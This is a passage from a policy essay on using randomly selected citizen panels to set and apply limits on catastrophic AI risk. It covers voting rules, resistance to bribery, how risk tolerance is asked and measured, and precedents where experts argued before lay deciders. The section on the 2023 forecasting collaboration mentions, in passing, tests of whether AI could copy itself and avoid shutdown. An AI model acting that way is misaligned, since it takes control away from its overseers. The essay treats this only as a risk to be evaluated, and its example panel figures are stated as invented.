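| 45% | 13% | under 0.001% | almost 0 |
| 55% | 82% | 1% | almost 0 |
| 60% | 97% | 9% | almost 0 |
| 70% | over 99.9% | 78% | almost 0 |
| 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 37% |

When 45% of the public would approve, a simple majority rule produces a wrong approval 13% of the time, and a two-thirds rule almost never does. When 55% would approve, the simple majority rule produces a wrong refusal 18% of the time, and the two-thirds rule 99% of the time. But a society might want broad agreement before accepting a catastrophic risk, and it wouldn't then consider a refusal at 55% support a mistake.

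A higher threshold also partly protects against biased volunteering. If the public were evenly divided, supporters of a release would have to accept invitations twice as often as opponents to make up two-thirds of the volunteers, and four times as often to make up 80%, the threshold that Spada and Peixoto find in several practical guides.

Members can also be wrong about the facts. Suppose each member has a 60% chance of judging correctly whether a model's risk is within the agreed limit. Under a simple majority rule, a panel of 100 approves an unsafe model 1.7% of the time and refuses a safe one 2.7% of the time. A two-thirds rule almost eliminates wrong approvals but raises wrong refusals to 91%. If half of all models were unsafe, the stricter rule would be better only if a wrong approval was more than about 50 times as bad as a wrong refusal. If one model in 100 were unsafe, a wrong approval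 would have to be about 5,000 times as bad. A ratio that high is plausible for a model that could kill millions, but not for one whose worst likely effect is a wave of fraud.

Requiring unanimity would make approval by a large panel nearly impossible. A panel of 12 would have a better chance, 89% if 99% of the public would approve. But requiring unanimity may prevent fewer wrong approvals than it seems to. The economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that it can make a jury more likely to convict an innocent person. A doubtful juror knows that her vote matters only if everyone else votes to convict, so she may treat their agreement as evidence and join them. A doubtful member of an AI panel could approve a release for the same reason.

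A two-thirds rule is the better choice for approving models that might cause a catastrophe. If support for approval falls between half and two-thirds, the panel could allow a restricted release or send the case to the legislature.

### Two panels in parallel

Having two panels hear the same case separately can show how much a verdict depends on who was drawn. If 55% of the public would approve and each panel has 100 members, the two verdicts will differ about 30% of the time by chance alone, so one disagreement is little evidence that the proceedings differed. The size of the gap between the votes is more informative, because chance alone would rarely put the panels more than 14 percentage points apart. If 75 members of one panel approved and only 50 of the other did, something in the proceedings probably caused the gap.

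Agreement between two panels is reassuring, but both could still be biased in the same way, for example because they read the same misleading briefing or attracted the same kind of volunteer. Organisers could give each panel different facilitators and briefing writers, but they would need more than two panels to separate the effect of the staff from the effect of the members.

Requiring both panels to approve would be a less strict safeguard than a two-thirds rule. It would cut wrong approvals from 13% to about 2% at 45% public support, but raise wrong refusals from 18% to 33% at 55% support. Spada and Peixoto knew of no case in which organisers had divided one large representative sample into parallel panels. They think results are easy to combine when every panel votes on the same fixed options, as it would in a yes-or-no vote. Results would be much harder to combine if panels wrote their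 own conditions for a release.

### Capture by companies and by organisers

Organised groups can easily dominate a consultation that anyone may join. Peixoto and Spada (2023), in *Reflections on the representativeness of citizens' assemblies and similar innovations*, recall that the Obama White House let the public vote on questions for the president. After a campaign by a pressure group, seven of the ten most popular questions about the budget concerned legalising marijuana. A lottery makes this much harder. Suppose an AI company has 10,000 devoted supporters in a country of 260 million adults. Even if every supporter accepted an invitation and only 4% of other people did, its supporters would hold, on average, about a tenth of one seat on a panel of 100.

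Recruiters can still undermine the lottery. In 2017 and 2018, a recruiter found seven members of the Irish Citizens' Assembly through personal contacts, and opponents of the assembly's recommendations then questioned whether the whole assembly was biased. An outside auditor should therefore check that each panel member was on the original list of invitations.

The political theorist Samuel Bagg, in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, argues that lotteries are most useful for overseeing people in power. Companies can influence who gets appointed or elected, offer officials well-paid jobs later, and rely on the assumptions officials share with other elites. People chosen by lot for a few days are much less exposed to all three. But if they have to write laws, they need long training and depend on the people who teach them and set the agenda. Bagg would therefore give them narrow yes-or-no questions,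 with a burden of proof fixed in advance and an advocate for each side. For example, a jury might decide whether officials had favoured a company over the public in approving a merger.

Critics of government by lottery, including Dimitri Landa, Ryan Pevnick and Lachlan Umbers, expect organisers and staff to gain great power over the members and to become targets for lobbyists. Bagg agrees with them about legislatures chosen by lot, but thinks narrow questions leave staff much less room to steer the members. His case is theoretical, but it fits what happened at the Global Assembly on climate in 2021, where the question was very broad and many members treated the facilitators as teachers.

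For AI, Bagg's argument supports having a panel decide whether a developer has proved that its model meets an existing limit, or whether a regulator was too lenient. Setting the limit is more open-ended and closer to legislation, so staff could influence it more. This is a drawback of standing thresholds, even though they need fewer panels. A narrow question still leaves some room for influence, because whoever writes the question and sets the burden of proof can favour one side before the panel meets.

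### Anonymity, pay and conflicts of interest

A company worth $500 billion could offer each of 51 panel members a $1 million bribe at a total cost of about 0.01% of its value. Bagg thinks authorities can police bribes and threats more easily than the subtle career incentives that affect officials. He points to the protections that trial juries have, including anonymity, media blackouts and monitoring after the trial. Organisers of an AI panel could publish the members' ages, regions and occupations but keep their names secret until well after the vote.

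A secret ballot also makes bribery less attractive, because the company can't check whether members voted as it paid them to. A unanimity rule weakens this protection, since an approval reveals that every member voted yes. Unanimity also lets a rival block a release by bribing one member, whereas under a two-thirds rule the rival might need to bribe 34.

Members of a reserve panel that serves for two years have more time than jurors on a short-lived jury to befriend company staff or start hoping for a job at an AI company. A ban on accepting work or money from AI companies for several years after they serve would help. Bagg's oversight juries would sit for a few weeks at most, partly to avoid this problem.

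Pay helps to attract people who would otherwise stay away. In *Participation in the Good Council*, Haselmayer (2025) studied an Austrian panel that decided how to give away an heiress's fortune. Pay mattered most to unemployed people, people with little interest in politics, and those who knew less about the subject. An AI panel should at least cover members' lost wages and childcare, using public funds and paying the same rate whatever the verdict.

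Shareholdings are a difficult conflict of interest because most American adults own some shares, often through a pension fund that includes Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia. Excluding all shareholders would leave a poorer and younger panel. The ethics rules for US federal employees offer a workable model. They generally ignore diversified funds, and let an employee work on a case involving a listed company if the employee's own shares in the affected companies are worth no more than $15,000. Organisers could apply the same limit to panellists' shares in the developer and its competitors, and exclude anyone who works for those companies or is a close relative of someone who does.

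Some conflicts of interest may incline a panel member to vote against a release. An illustrator who has lost work to AI has a personal interest in the outcome, but so do millions of other people, and a panel without any of them would be less representative. Organisers should exclude only people who stand to gain or lose from the particular decision in a way that few others do. They should also not let companies reject individual members, as lawyers can in American jury trials, because a company could use this power to remove sceptics.

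Companies should communicate with members only at hearings where the other side can respond, or in writing that both sides can read. For AI panels, the rule also has to cover chatbots, because a member who asks ChatGPT to explain a technical report on an OpenAI model is getting private advice from a product of the company whose release is under review. Organisers could ban chatbots until after the vote, or provide a tool that an independent body has tested and keep a record of its answers. Neither measure would undo the effect of years of advertising and everyday use before the lottery.

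## Asking lay people how much catastrophic risk they would tolerate

Even a well-drawn panel with a sensible voting rule can produce a poor threshold if its members can't express how much risk they would accept. Hardly anyone has had to choose between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in a million chance of a disaster. Researchers have tried to learn what people would tolerate by studying their behaviour, surveying their attitudes, asking them to trade risk against money, and having them deliberate.

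### Tolerance inferred from behaviour

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from accident statistics. He assumed that society reaches an acceptable balance of risk and benefit by trial and error, so the deaths it tolerates show what it will accept. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with the monetary value of the benefit for activities such as skiing, flying and using electricity. He concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones with the same benefit. He also concluded that the risk they accept rises with about the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would justify eight times the risk.

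But people may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or can't avoid it. A worker in a dangerous mill may be unable to find another job. Starr's assumption also fails for human extinction, because nobody would be left to correct the error. His method could at most help a panel judge smaller AI harms that have already happened many times, such as fraud.

### Tolerance stated in surveys

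In "How Safe Is Safe Enough?" (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues directly asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, how much risk they would accept from 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, handguns and skiing. Participants said whether each one was acceptable at its present level of risk, could be riskier, or would have to be safer, and in the last two cases by how many times.

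The participants thought most of the risks were too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption that society has already found an acceptable balance. They accepted more risk from activities they considered more beneficial. They also rated the risks on nine traits, which fell into two main groups. Later research called these "dread" (risks that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal) and "unknown" (risks that seem new and poorly understood). People generally want stricter limits on risks they dread or find unfamiliar. An AI catastrophe would probably score high on both, so a panel might set a much lower limit for it than for a familiar danger that kills as many people.

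An answer such as "ten times safer" doesn't give a usable threshold by itself, because the threshold depends on how large the person thinks the current risk is. If one panel member believes the current risk is 1 in 1,000 and another believes it is 1 in a million, the same answer means a threshold of 1 in 10,000 for the first and 1 in 10 million for the second.

Economists usually measure risk tolerance in money. If workers demand an extra $1,000 a year to take a job with a 1 in 10,000 higher chance of death, they value a life at $10 million. The economist Charles I. Jones applies this method to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US output per person. He also notes that during the pandemic the United States effectively gave up about 4% of its output to deal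 with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

The $10 million figure also implies that someone who expected AI to be worth $1,000 a year to them would accept at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of dying from it. But the figure is based on small risks to individuals, and a parent might demand far more to accept a risk of their children dying too. Poor people also have less money to spend on avoiding a risk, so a worldwide limit based on willingness to pay would give their lives less weight.

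In 2001, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published a more deliberative method. Participants received standard summaries of the hazards at a fictional school, including the expected deaths and the uncertainty. They ranked the hazards alone, then as a group, and then alone again. Comparing the two individual rankings shows how much discussion changed each person's view, which a single group vote can't show. But the rankings show only which hazards people want to reduce first, so a panel would still have to decide how much of each to accept.

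### Common errors in the answers

People find it very hard to tell very small probabilities apart. In "Making Low Probabilities Useful" (2001), Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman told different groups that a chemical plant carried a risk of death of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. The groups' ratings of the plant hardly differed, although the largest risk was 100 times the smallest. Ratings followed the probabilities only when people could compare the plant with detailed descriptions of more familiar risks at several points on the scale.

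The period over which a risk is stated also affects how people respond to it. *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) discusses what makes people protect themselves against rare but severe losses. In an earlier experiment, the same three psychologists told some drivers that the chance of dying on a single car trip was about 1 in 3.5 million, and told others that the chance over a lifetime of driving was about 1 in 100. Only 10% of the first group expected to wear seat belts more often, compared with 39% of the second, even though both figures described the same danger. A panel that sees the risk of one AI release might likewise accept more risk than a panel that sees the total over ten years.

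People also respond less than they should to larger numbers of deaths. In 1997 David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. People seem to have considered the share of potential victims saved as well as the number, so they valued each life less when more people were in danger. A panel could make the same mistake by setting almost the same risk limit for a disaster that kills a million people as for one that kills a hundred million.

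The format of the question can affect answers even more. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. People who answered in percentages gave a median of a few per cent. When the researchers asked for an answer in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of rare events, the median was below 1 in 10 million. These were estimates of how likely extinction is, but answers about how much risk people would tolerate could vary in the same way.

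People's estimates also stay too close to any number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. Amos Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, then asked what percentage of UN members were African countries. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. An expert who mentions a 20% risk of catastrophe before the panel votes could have a similar effect, even if nobody believes the expert.

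Many people answer that the only tolerable risk is zero. W. Kip Viscusi and colleagues found that shoppers would pay more to cut the injuries from an insecticide from 5 per 10,000 bottles to none than to cut them from 15 to 10. But Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner (2000) found that many people who said they would never trade away certain values, whatever the benefit, relented when the experimenters made the harm small or unlikely, or asked them to think of counterexamples. A panel that records "zero" without showing what would have to be given up to reach it may therefore record a strong feeling instead of a limit that its members would defend.

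### What surveys about AI have measured

Most surveys about AI measure how likely people think a catastrophe is, how worried they are, or whether they want regulation, but not how much risk they would tolerate. Someone may think a catastrophe is unlikely and still refuse to accept any chance of it. Wanting strict regulation is also compatible with accepting a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe in return for better medicines.

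*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) compared the views of 118 AI experts and 396 American voters in October 2023. Participants rated the likelihood and impact of 18 kinds of harm, from loss of privacy to human extinction. The voters rated the harms as more likely and more damaging than the experts did, and were more eager to slow AI development. More than half of each group wanted international bodies to manage the risks.

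That survey is now three years old, and because of the weighting, the voters' answers carried only about as much information as 141 fully random responses. It also couldn't have captured a strict limit, because people gave likelihoods on a slider that started at 0% and moved in steps of one percentage point. The smallest answer above zero was 1%, which is 10,000 times one in a million. The lowest answer in an older survey, reproduced in GovAI's *Appendix B*, was "less than 5% chance", which covers both 4% and one in a billion.

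Other scales don't use probabilities. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to place AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 1,100 people rated the risk of AI escaping human control lower, on average, than the risk of criminals misusing AI. Those ratings don't show which of the two they would accept at a given probability. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) comes closer to measuring tolerance because it asked people to weigh risks against benefits and explain how far they accept AI for legal tasks. But it also uses ratings, and the risks in its scenario were far from catastrophic.

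Estimates of how likely a catastrophe is also depend on who is asked and how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people arriving at an event at Harvard gave a median chance of 40–60% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. AI researchers had given a median of 5% in 2023. The Harvard attendees had chosen to come to an event on the subject, and the two surveys differed in wording and answer options. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reports that the share of researchers who put the chance above 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%, depending on the wording.

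Words such as "likely" are vaguer still. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 American voters in May and June 2026, in which 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. In Australia, Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) found that 25% thought AI presented a risk of human extinction within twenty years. The two shares are almost equal, although thinking that extinction is likely is a much stronger belief than seeing some risk of it.

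Public support for regulation is clearer. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, reports that nearly eight in ten Americans consider regulation urgent. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, treated views on regulation and expectations of extinction separately. A regulator can't tell from either paper how much risk the public would allow.

The same is true of the best-known attempt to involve the public in setting priorities for AI risk, described in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023). Over two weeks in June 2023, 1,000 Americans gave their views on what matters most in keeping the public safe from AI, mostly by choosing between pairs of statements. The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements, and participants added the rest. The top-ranked statement was about people understanding AI and not relying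 on it too much, narrowly ahead of one calling for sufficient regulation. A call to get rid of regulations ranked last.

Only six participants later discussed the results with OpenAI, so most of the exercise involved no deliberation. The organisers also removed statements they couldn't act on, including one that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI" at all. This made sense for designing tests for AI models, but a panel on tolerable risk would have to keep such a statement, because it may be the view of the members who would accept no risk.

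*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports an Australian survey that asked 933 people whether they would accept a stated chance of catastrophe. About half would not accept even a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. About 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. In the same survey, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.

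These answers suggest that many people would give up a lot to avoid a catastrophe. A 40-year-old who expects to live another 40 years, and cares only about living as long as possible, should accept the offer of 20 extra years at any immediate risk of death below one in three. People who refused the offer at a 1% risk were probably thinking of others as well, or didn't believe in the benefits. Many supporters of a 50-year delay would die before it ended.

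But the survey doesn't establish a threshold. People can support a delay that cuts the risk to 0.5% without finding 0.5% acceptable. And if 94% wanted aviation-level safety but only half refused a 1% risk, at least 44% wanted that level of safety without refusing the risk. Some of them may have been thinking of everyday AI products when they answered the aviation question, and others may have changed their answer once they saw a benefit.

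"As safe as aviation" could also mean limits that differ by a factor of more than 450. The American standard for each kind of catastrophic aircraft failure, applied to an AI system that runs all year, would allow a chance of about 1 in 114,000 a year. Noetel cites a 1 in 30 million risk of death per flight, or 1 in 7.5 million a year for someone who takes four flights a year. He also puts aviation deaths at about 150 a year. An event that kills 8 billion people would cause the same average number of deaths if its chance were about 1 in 53 million a year.

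### A protocol for a panel

A panel can reduce these errors by answering the same question in several forms and discussing any contradictions between the answers. The following example uses invented answers from a panel of 100 people.

The organisers define the harm before anyone names a probability, because "catastrophic" is too vague. Journal of Cyber Policy's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* uses the word for harm that kills more than 1,000 Australians a year, a threshold below Australia's annual road deaths. This panel considers an event in which frontier models cause between one million and ten million deaths within a year. Its limit on the probability covers the whole industry for one year. The panel would repeat the exercise for human extinction, since members may think extinction is much worse than the number of deaths implies.

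Members then see a list of familiar dangers and how likely each one is. Pandemics have killed at least a million people about four times since 1900, or roughly a 1 in 30 chance each year. An eruption as large as Tambora's in 1815 has between a 1 in 500 and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, and an asteroid a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years. The list helps members understand the probabilities, but the organisers should explain that nobody chose these dangers, so they don't set a standard for dangers that companies create.

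The ladder must keep the chance of an event separate from a person's own chance of dying in it. If an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening and would kill a million of the world's 8 billion people, each person's risk of dying in it is about 1 in 80 million. A panel member who compared the 1 in 10,000 figure with an American's yearly risk of dying on the road, about 1 in 8,600, would think the two risks were similar, but the road risk is more than 9,000 times as large as each person's risk from the event.

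Next, members choose between pairs of options. In one, companies release models that save 100,000 lives a year through better medicine but carry a stated yearly chance of the disaster. In the other, companies don't release the models and those lives are lost. Each member makes this choice for chances of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. The highest chance a member accepts is that member's tolerance. This works better than asking for a number outright, because members always see how many lives would be lost without the release.

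To test for anchoring, the organisers split the panel at random. Half the members start at 1 in 100 and work down, and the other half start at 1 in a million and work up. The two groups do this separately, before any discussion, so neither hears the other's starting number.

Individual interviews then check whether each member's answers are consistent. A member who accepts a 1 in 10,000 risk each year should also accept about 1 in 1,000 over ten years. A member who accepts some chance of a million deaths shouldn't accept a higher chance of ten million. The interviewer also explains that refusing a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths means giving up 100,000 saved lives a year to avoid an average of 1,000 deaths. Members may still refuse, for example because they think companies have no right to impose the risk, but they should understand the trade they are making.

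If a member accepts none of the chances, the interviewer asks whether they would accept 1 in a billion, and why. Some may object to any imposed risk on principle, while others may not believe the promised benefits or the risk estimates and might change their minds if the evidence improved. The interviewer shouldn't pressure anyone to give a number, because refusing every number is a legitimate answer.

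To start the deliberation, the organisers show the panel the first answers without names and explain how far the two halves' answers differ. Members explain their reasons in small groups, hear the strongest arguments for stricter and looser limits, and then answer the same questions again. They answer in secret because some members may otherwise move towards the middle to avoid standing out.

The table shows how many members chose each level as their limit.

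| Highest yearly chance accepted | First answers, half starting at 1 in 100 | First answers, half starting at 1 in a million | Whole panel after deliberation | Members who would accept this chance after deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14 | 6 | 17 | 25 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 12 | 10 | 27 | 52 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 7 | 13 | 22 | 74 |
| 1 in a million | 4 | 10 | 14 | 88 |
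| None of these | 4 | 8 | 12 | – |

In the first round, the median was 1 in 10,000 for the half that started high and 1 in 100,000 for the half that started low. If the organisers had used only one starting point, their choice could have changed the limit tenfold without anyone noticing. If the halves still differ this much after deliberation, the panel should publish both medians and present neither as its settled view.

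The threshold depends on how the panel combines its members' final answers. The median is 1 in 10,000, which 52 members would accept, enough for a simple majority. A two-thirds rule needs 67 votes, so the limit falls to 1 in 100,000, which 74 members would accept. An 80% rule would lower it to 1 in a million, and requiring unanimity would rule out every chance on the list. The mean is about 1 in 1,000, but the panel shouldn't use it because the eight most tolerant members account for four-fifths of it.

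The limit also depends on which side needs the two-thirds. If companies may release models unless two-thirds of the panel objects, the panel forbids a 1 in 1,000 chance, which 75 members refuse, but allows a 1 in 10,000 chance, which only 48 refuse. The same answers therefore give a limit ten times looser than if releases needed two-thirds approval. The organisers should settle this before the first vote, or they could choose whichever version gives the limit they prefer.

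The panel should publish how many members chose each option, along with its threshold. A regulator who saw only "1 in 10,000" wouldn't know that nearly half the panel wanted a stricter limit, or that 12 members would accept none of the listed risks. The result was also close. If two of the members who chose 1 in 10,000 had chosen 1 in 100,000 instead, there would have been no simple majority for 1 in 10,000, and the limit under that rule would have been ten times stricter. Smaller steps between the options, such as 1 in 30,000, would make this jump smaller.

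## Experts arguing opposing cases before lay deciders

A panel that has set a limit, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, still has to find out whether the risk from AI exceeds it. Its members can't test a frontier model or check a risk estimate themselves, so they have to rely on specialists, who disagree enormously.

### Forecasters who stayed apart

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes an attempt to narrow the disagreement. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by the project's funder and others in the effective altruism movement.

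The sceptics and concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. By the end the figures were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. Spread evenly over the 77 years to 2100, the final estimates are about 1 in 64,000 a year for the sceptics and 1 in 350 for the concerned group. A panel with an annual limit of 1 in 10,000 would therefore allow or forbid the whole industry depending on which group it believed.

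Each group understood the other's arguments and could summarise them well, and both thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group saw a precedent in the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived.

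Participants also looked for evidence due by 2030 that might reduce their disagreement. One of the best candidates was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow their 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 points.

These forecasts date from 2023, and the models built since may have changed some minds. The journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), presents the project as a test of the limits of such exchanges. Members of a citizen panel have no published position to defend, so they may change their minds more easily than the forecasters did. But they can't expect the experts to agree during a four-day hearing. The sceptics said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views more than theory would, which is a good reason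 to give demonstrations plenty of time.

### The science court

The best-known plan for having experts argue opposing cases before a neutral body is the science court. Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, proposed it in 1967. According to *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010), he worried about "mixed decisions", which combine unsettled science with political or moral choices. Governments took advice on these from committees whose members often had preconceived ideas and little public accountability. Kantrowitz wanted to separate scientific questions from political ones and judges from advocates, and to publish the results. In 1975 he added cross-examination.

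The following year, a White House task force under Kantrowitz worked out a procedure:

1. Interested groups propose how they would argue each side, and the court picks the advocates much as a government agency picks contractors.
2. The advocates list their factual claims and identify those that both sides accept.
3. They argue the disputed claims in public and cross-examine each other.
4. The judges publish a statement of the agreed facts, their findings on the disputed ones, and the questions that nobody can yet answer.

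*Science Court Experiment*, an official abstract of the project, describes the science court's judges as scientifically trained people, not lay people, with no involvement in the field under dispute. They would rule only on facts and recommend no action. A citizen panel would make the value judgement that the science court left to others, and unless someone else ruled on the facts, the panel would have to do that too. Allan Mazur, a sociologist on the task force, writes that a layman has great difficulty sorting out who is saying what when experts on both sides state their positions defensively (Mazur, 1981).

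About 250 people came to a meeting on the plan in September 1976, and by January the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had endorsed a trial. Then Jimmy Carter replaced Gerald Ford as president, and the White House lost interest.

Many critics doubted that the court could separate facts from values. The physicist Barry Casper argued that choosing which factual questions matter already involves political judgement. Dorothy Nelkin, a sociologist of science, didn't think anyone could find judges without a predisposition, and Richard Talbott added that anyone competent to follow a dispute had probably taken a side. The law professor Abraham Sofaer thought adversarial hearings were better at ensuring fairness than at finding the truth. Others feared that the public would treat the rulings as final, and that scientists in the minority would lose their funding.

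Lay members are less likely than experts to have taken a side, and hardly anyone would mistake their findings for settled science. But Casper's objection applies to them in full. If a panel asks whether a model can help a novice make a virus, someone has chosen that question over whether the model deceives its users.

Kantrowitz (1995) replied to the critics in *The Separation of Facts and Values* that "you can better separate facts and values if you try". He proposed that any scientist who addresses the public on policy should be ready to answer questions from expert adversaries.

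*The Science Court* (Mazur, 1993) offers some evidence for this view from small university trials. In one, Mazur refereed a dispute over whether electromagnetic fields from power lines damage health. Two scientists who thought they do gave him a list of factual claims, which their opponents called vague and untestable. He sent the opponents a revised list, and they generally found it much better. The two sides had been involved in the controversy for three years and testified at the same hearings, but had never discussed their disagreement directly.

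In these trials, the two sides usually found that they disagreed about less than they had thought. The remaining disputes always resulted from missing data, so Mazur concluded that the court didn't need judges. A referee could help the two sides write a list of agreed facts and a shorter list of disputed ones.

A referee could prepare such lists for an AI panel before its members arrive, but the lists would not settle the main dispute. Much of the forecasters' disagreement came from how far they trusted long theoretical arguments, and no test due soon will resolve that. Unlike a science court, which could report that nobody knows, a citizen panel would still have to reach a decision.

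### The power line in Minnesota

The science court came closest to hearing a real case in Minnesota, where utilities were building a high-voltage line across farmland. MinnPost's *In the 1970s some Minnesota farmers were very upset about a plan* (2020) reports that a state council held public hearings, rejected claims that the line would harm health, and allowed construction. The state's Supreme Court upheld the decision. Protesters blocked surveyors and damaged equipment, and opponents of the line shot and injured a guard.

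Early in 1977 Minnesota's new governor, Rudy Perpich, suggested a science court. A mediator opened negotiations between the utilities and the power line's opponents, but the two sides never agreed on a procedure, and the attempt had failed by the spring of 1978. Some protesters still supported the idea in December 1977. The Minnesota Historical Society's *Power Line Controversy* describes a protest newsletter from that month with articles in favour of a science court and a halt to construction.

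Kantrowitz's supporters blamed the failure on timing, because the dispute was already well advanced. Mazur's trials suggest the problem is more general, since in every one the side losing the policy fight wanted to take part and the winning side had to be pushed. AI companies would be on the winning side because they can already release their models. A panel will therefore mostly hear from critics unless a law makes release conditional on the company's participation.

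### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

At about the same time, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked lay people to judge a dispute over recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genes from different organisms, and they completed the task. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for experiments at the P3 level, the second-highest of four physical containment levels set by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned that "something could crawl out of the laboratory", according to Time's *Doomsday*.

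In the summer of 1976 the Cambridge city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. In August the city manager appointed the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to study the danger. He chose the members himself instead of drawing them by lot. None of them was a research scientist, though several worked in health. The eight deciding members included a former mayor who sold heating oil, a structural engineer, a doctor, and a nun who was also a nurse.

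The board met for more than 100 hours over about four months and heard scientists on both sides. In November it held a debate in which supporters and opponents of the research presented their cases and questioned one another, while its members acted as a jury. The city extended the moratorium while the board finished its work.

In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research in P3 laboratories, with conditions that went beyond the NIH's rules. Laboratories had to train their workers and write a safety manual. Each institution's biohazards committee had to include a laboratory technician and someone from the community. P3 experiments had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, and institutions had to check whether any had escaped, including into workers' bodies. In February the council passed an ordinance that adopted the recommendations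 and also banned P4 experiments.

Scientists on both sides praised the board. They included George Wald, a Nobel laureate who had campaigned against the research, and Matthew Meselson, who chaired Harvard's biochemistry department, according to The Harvard Crimson. A permanent city committee then took over the monitoring. *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) reports that three former board members were still advising the committee in December 1977.

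Cambridge is the best precedent for lay people judging a dispute between experts about a new and possibly catastrophic technology. It also shows why a panel should be able to attach conditions, since a simple yes or no would have left one side with nothing. But the city manager may have picked unusually capable people, so the case doesn't prove that a random group would do as well. The board could also start from the NIH's detailed rules and ask whether they were strict enough, whereas an AI panel would have no such rules unless a regulator or an earlier panel had written them. Inspection would also be harder, because a city can inspect a laboratory inside its borders but not every copy of a model.

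### How juries weigh experts who disagree

Trial juries often hear experts who contradict each other. Shari Diamond, Neil Vidmar and colleagues recorded the deliberations of real juries in 50 civil cases in Arizona. The jurors compared the experts' explanations, looked for gaps, and discussed how much each side had paid its experts, rather than simply accepting what they were told.

Jurors in mock trials seem to fall back on an expert's status when they can't follow the argument. In 1996 Joel Cooper and colleagues showed people a trial about whether an industrial chemical had caused a man's illness. Impressive credentials made the plaintiff's expert more convincing when he used complicated language, but made little difference when he used simple language. In a later experiment, Cooper and Isaac Neuhaus found that people distrusted highly paid experts who testified often, especially when the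 testimony was complicated.

Hearing an opposing expert doesn't always help lay people judge evidence. In 2008 Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera gave mock jurors either a sound study or a flawed one, and in some of the trials a second expert pointed out the flaws. The second expert made jurors more sceptical of the evidence in general, but no better at telling the flawed study from the sound one. An AI company or its critics could exploit this by hiring an expert to attack a good safety test.

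Judges can also appoint neutral experts. In 1996 the American judge Sam Pointer asked four scientists to review claims that silicone breast implants caused diseases such as lupus. After two years they reported that the evidence didn't support a link, which greatly weakened the remaining lawsuits. A neutral expert can save lay people from choosing between two hired ones, but can also tempt them to let the expert decide. That is risky for AI, where even well-informed people without a financial interest give estimates of the risk that differ a hundredfold.

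Australian courts often have opposing experts testify together, a practice lawyers call "hot-tubbing". The experts first meet and write down where they agree and disagree, then answer questions together from the judge, the lawyers and each other. Judges who favour the method say experts exaggerate less when a colleague can correct them at once. Nearly all experience with the method comes from judges sitting without juries, but it should suit a citizen panel too, because the joint statement serves the same purpose as Mazur's lists.

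### AI systems that argue opposite sides

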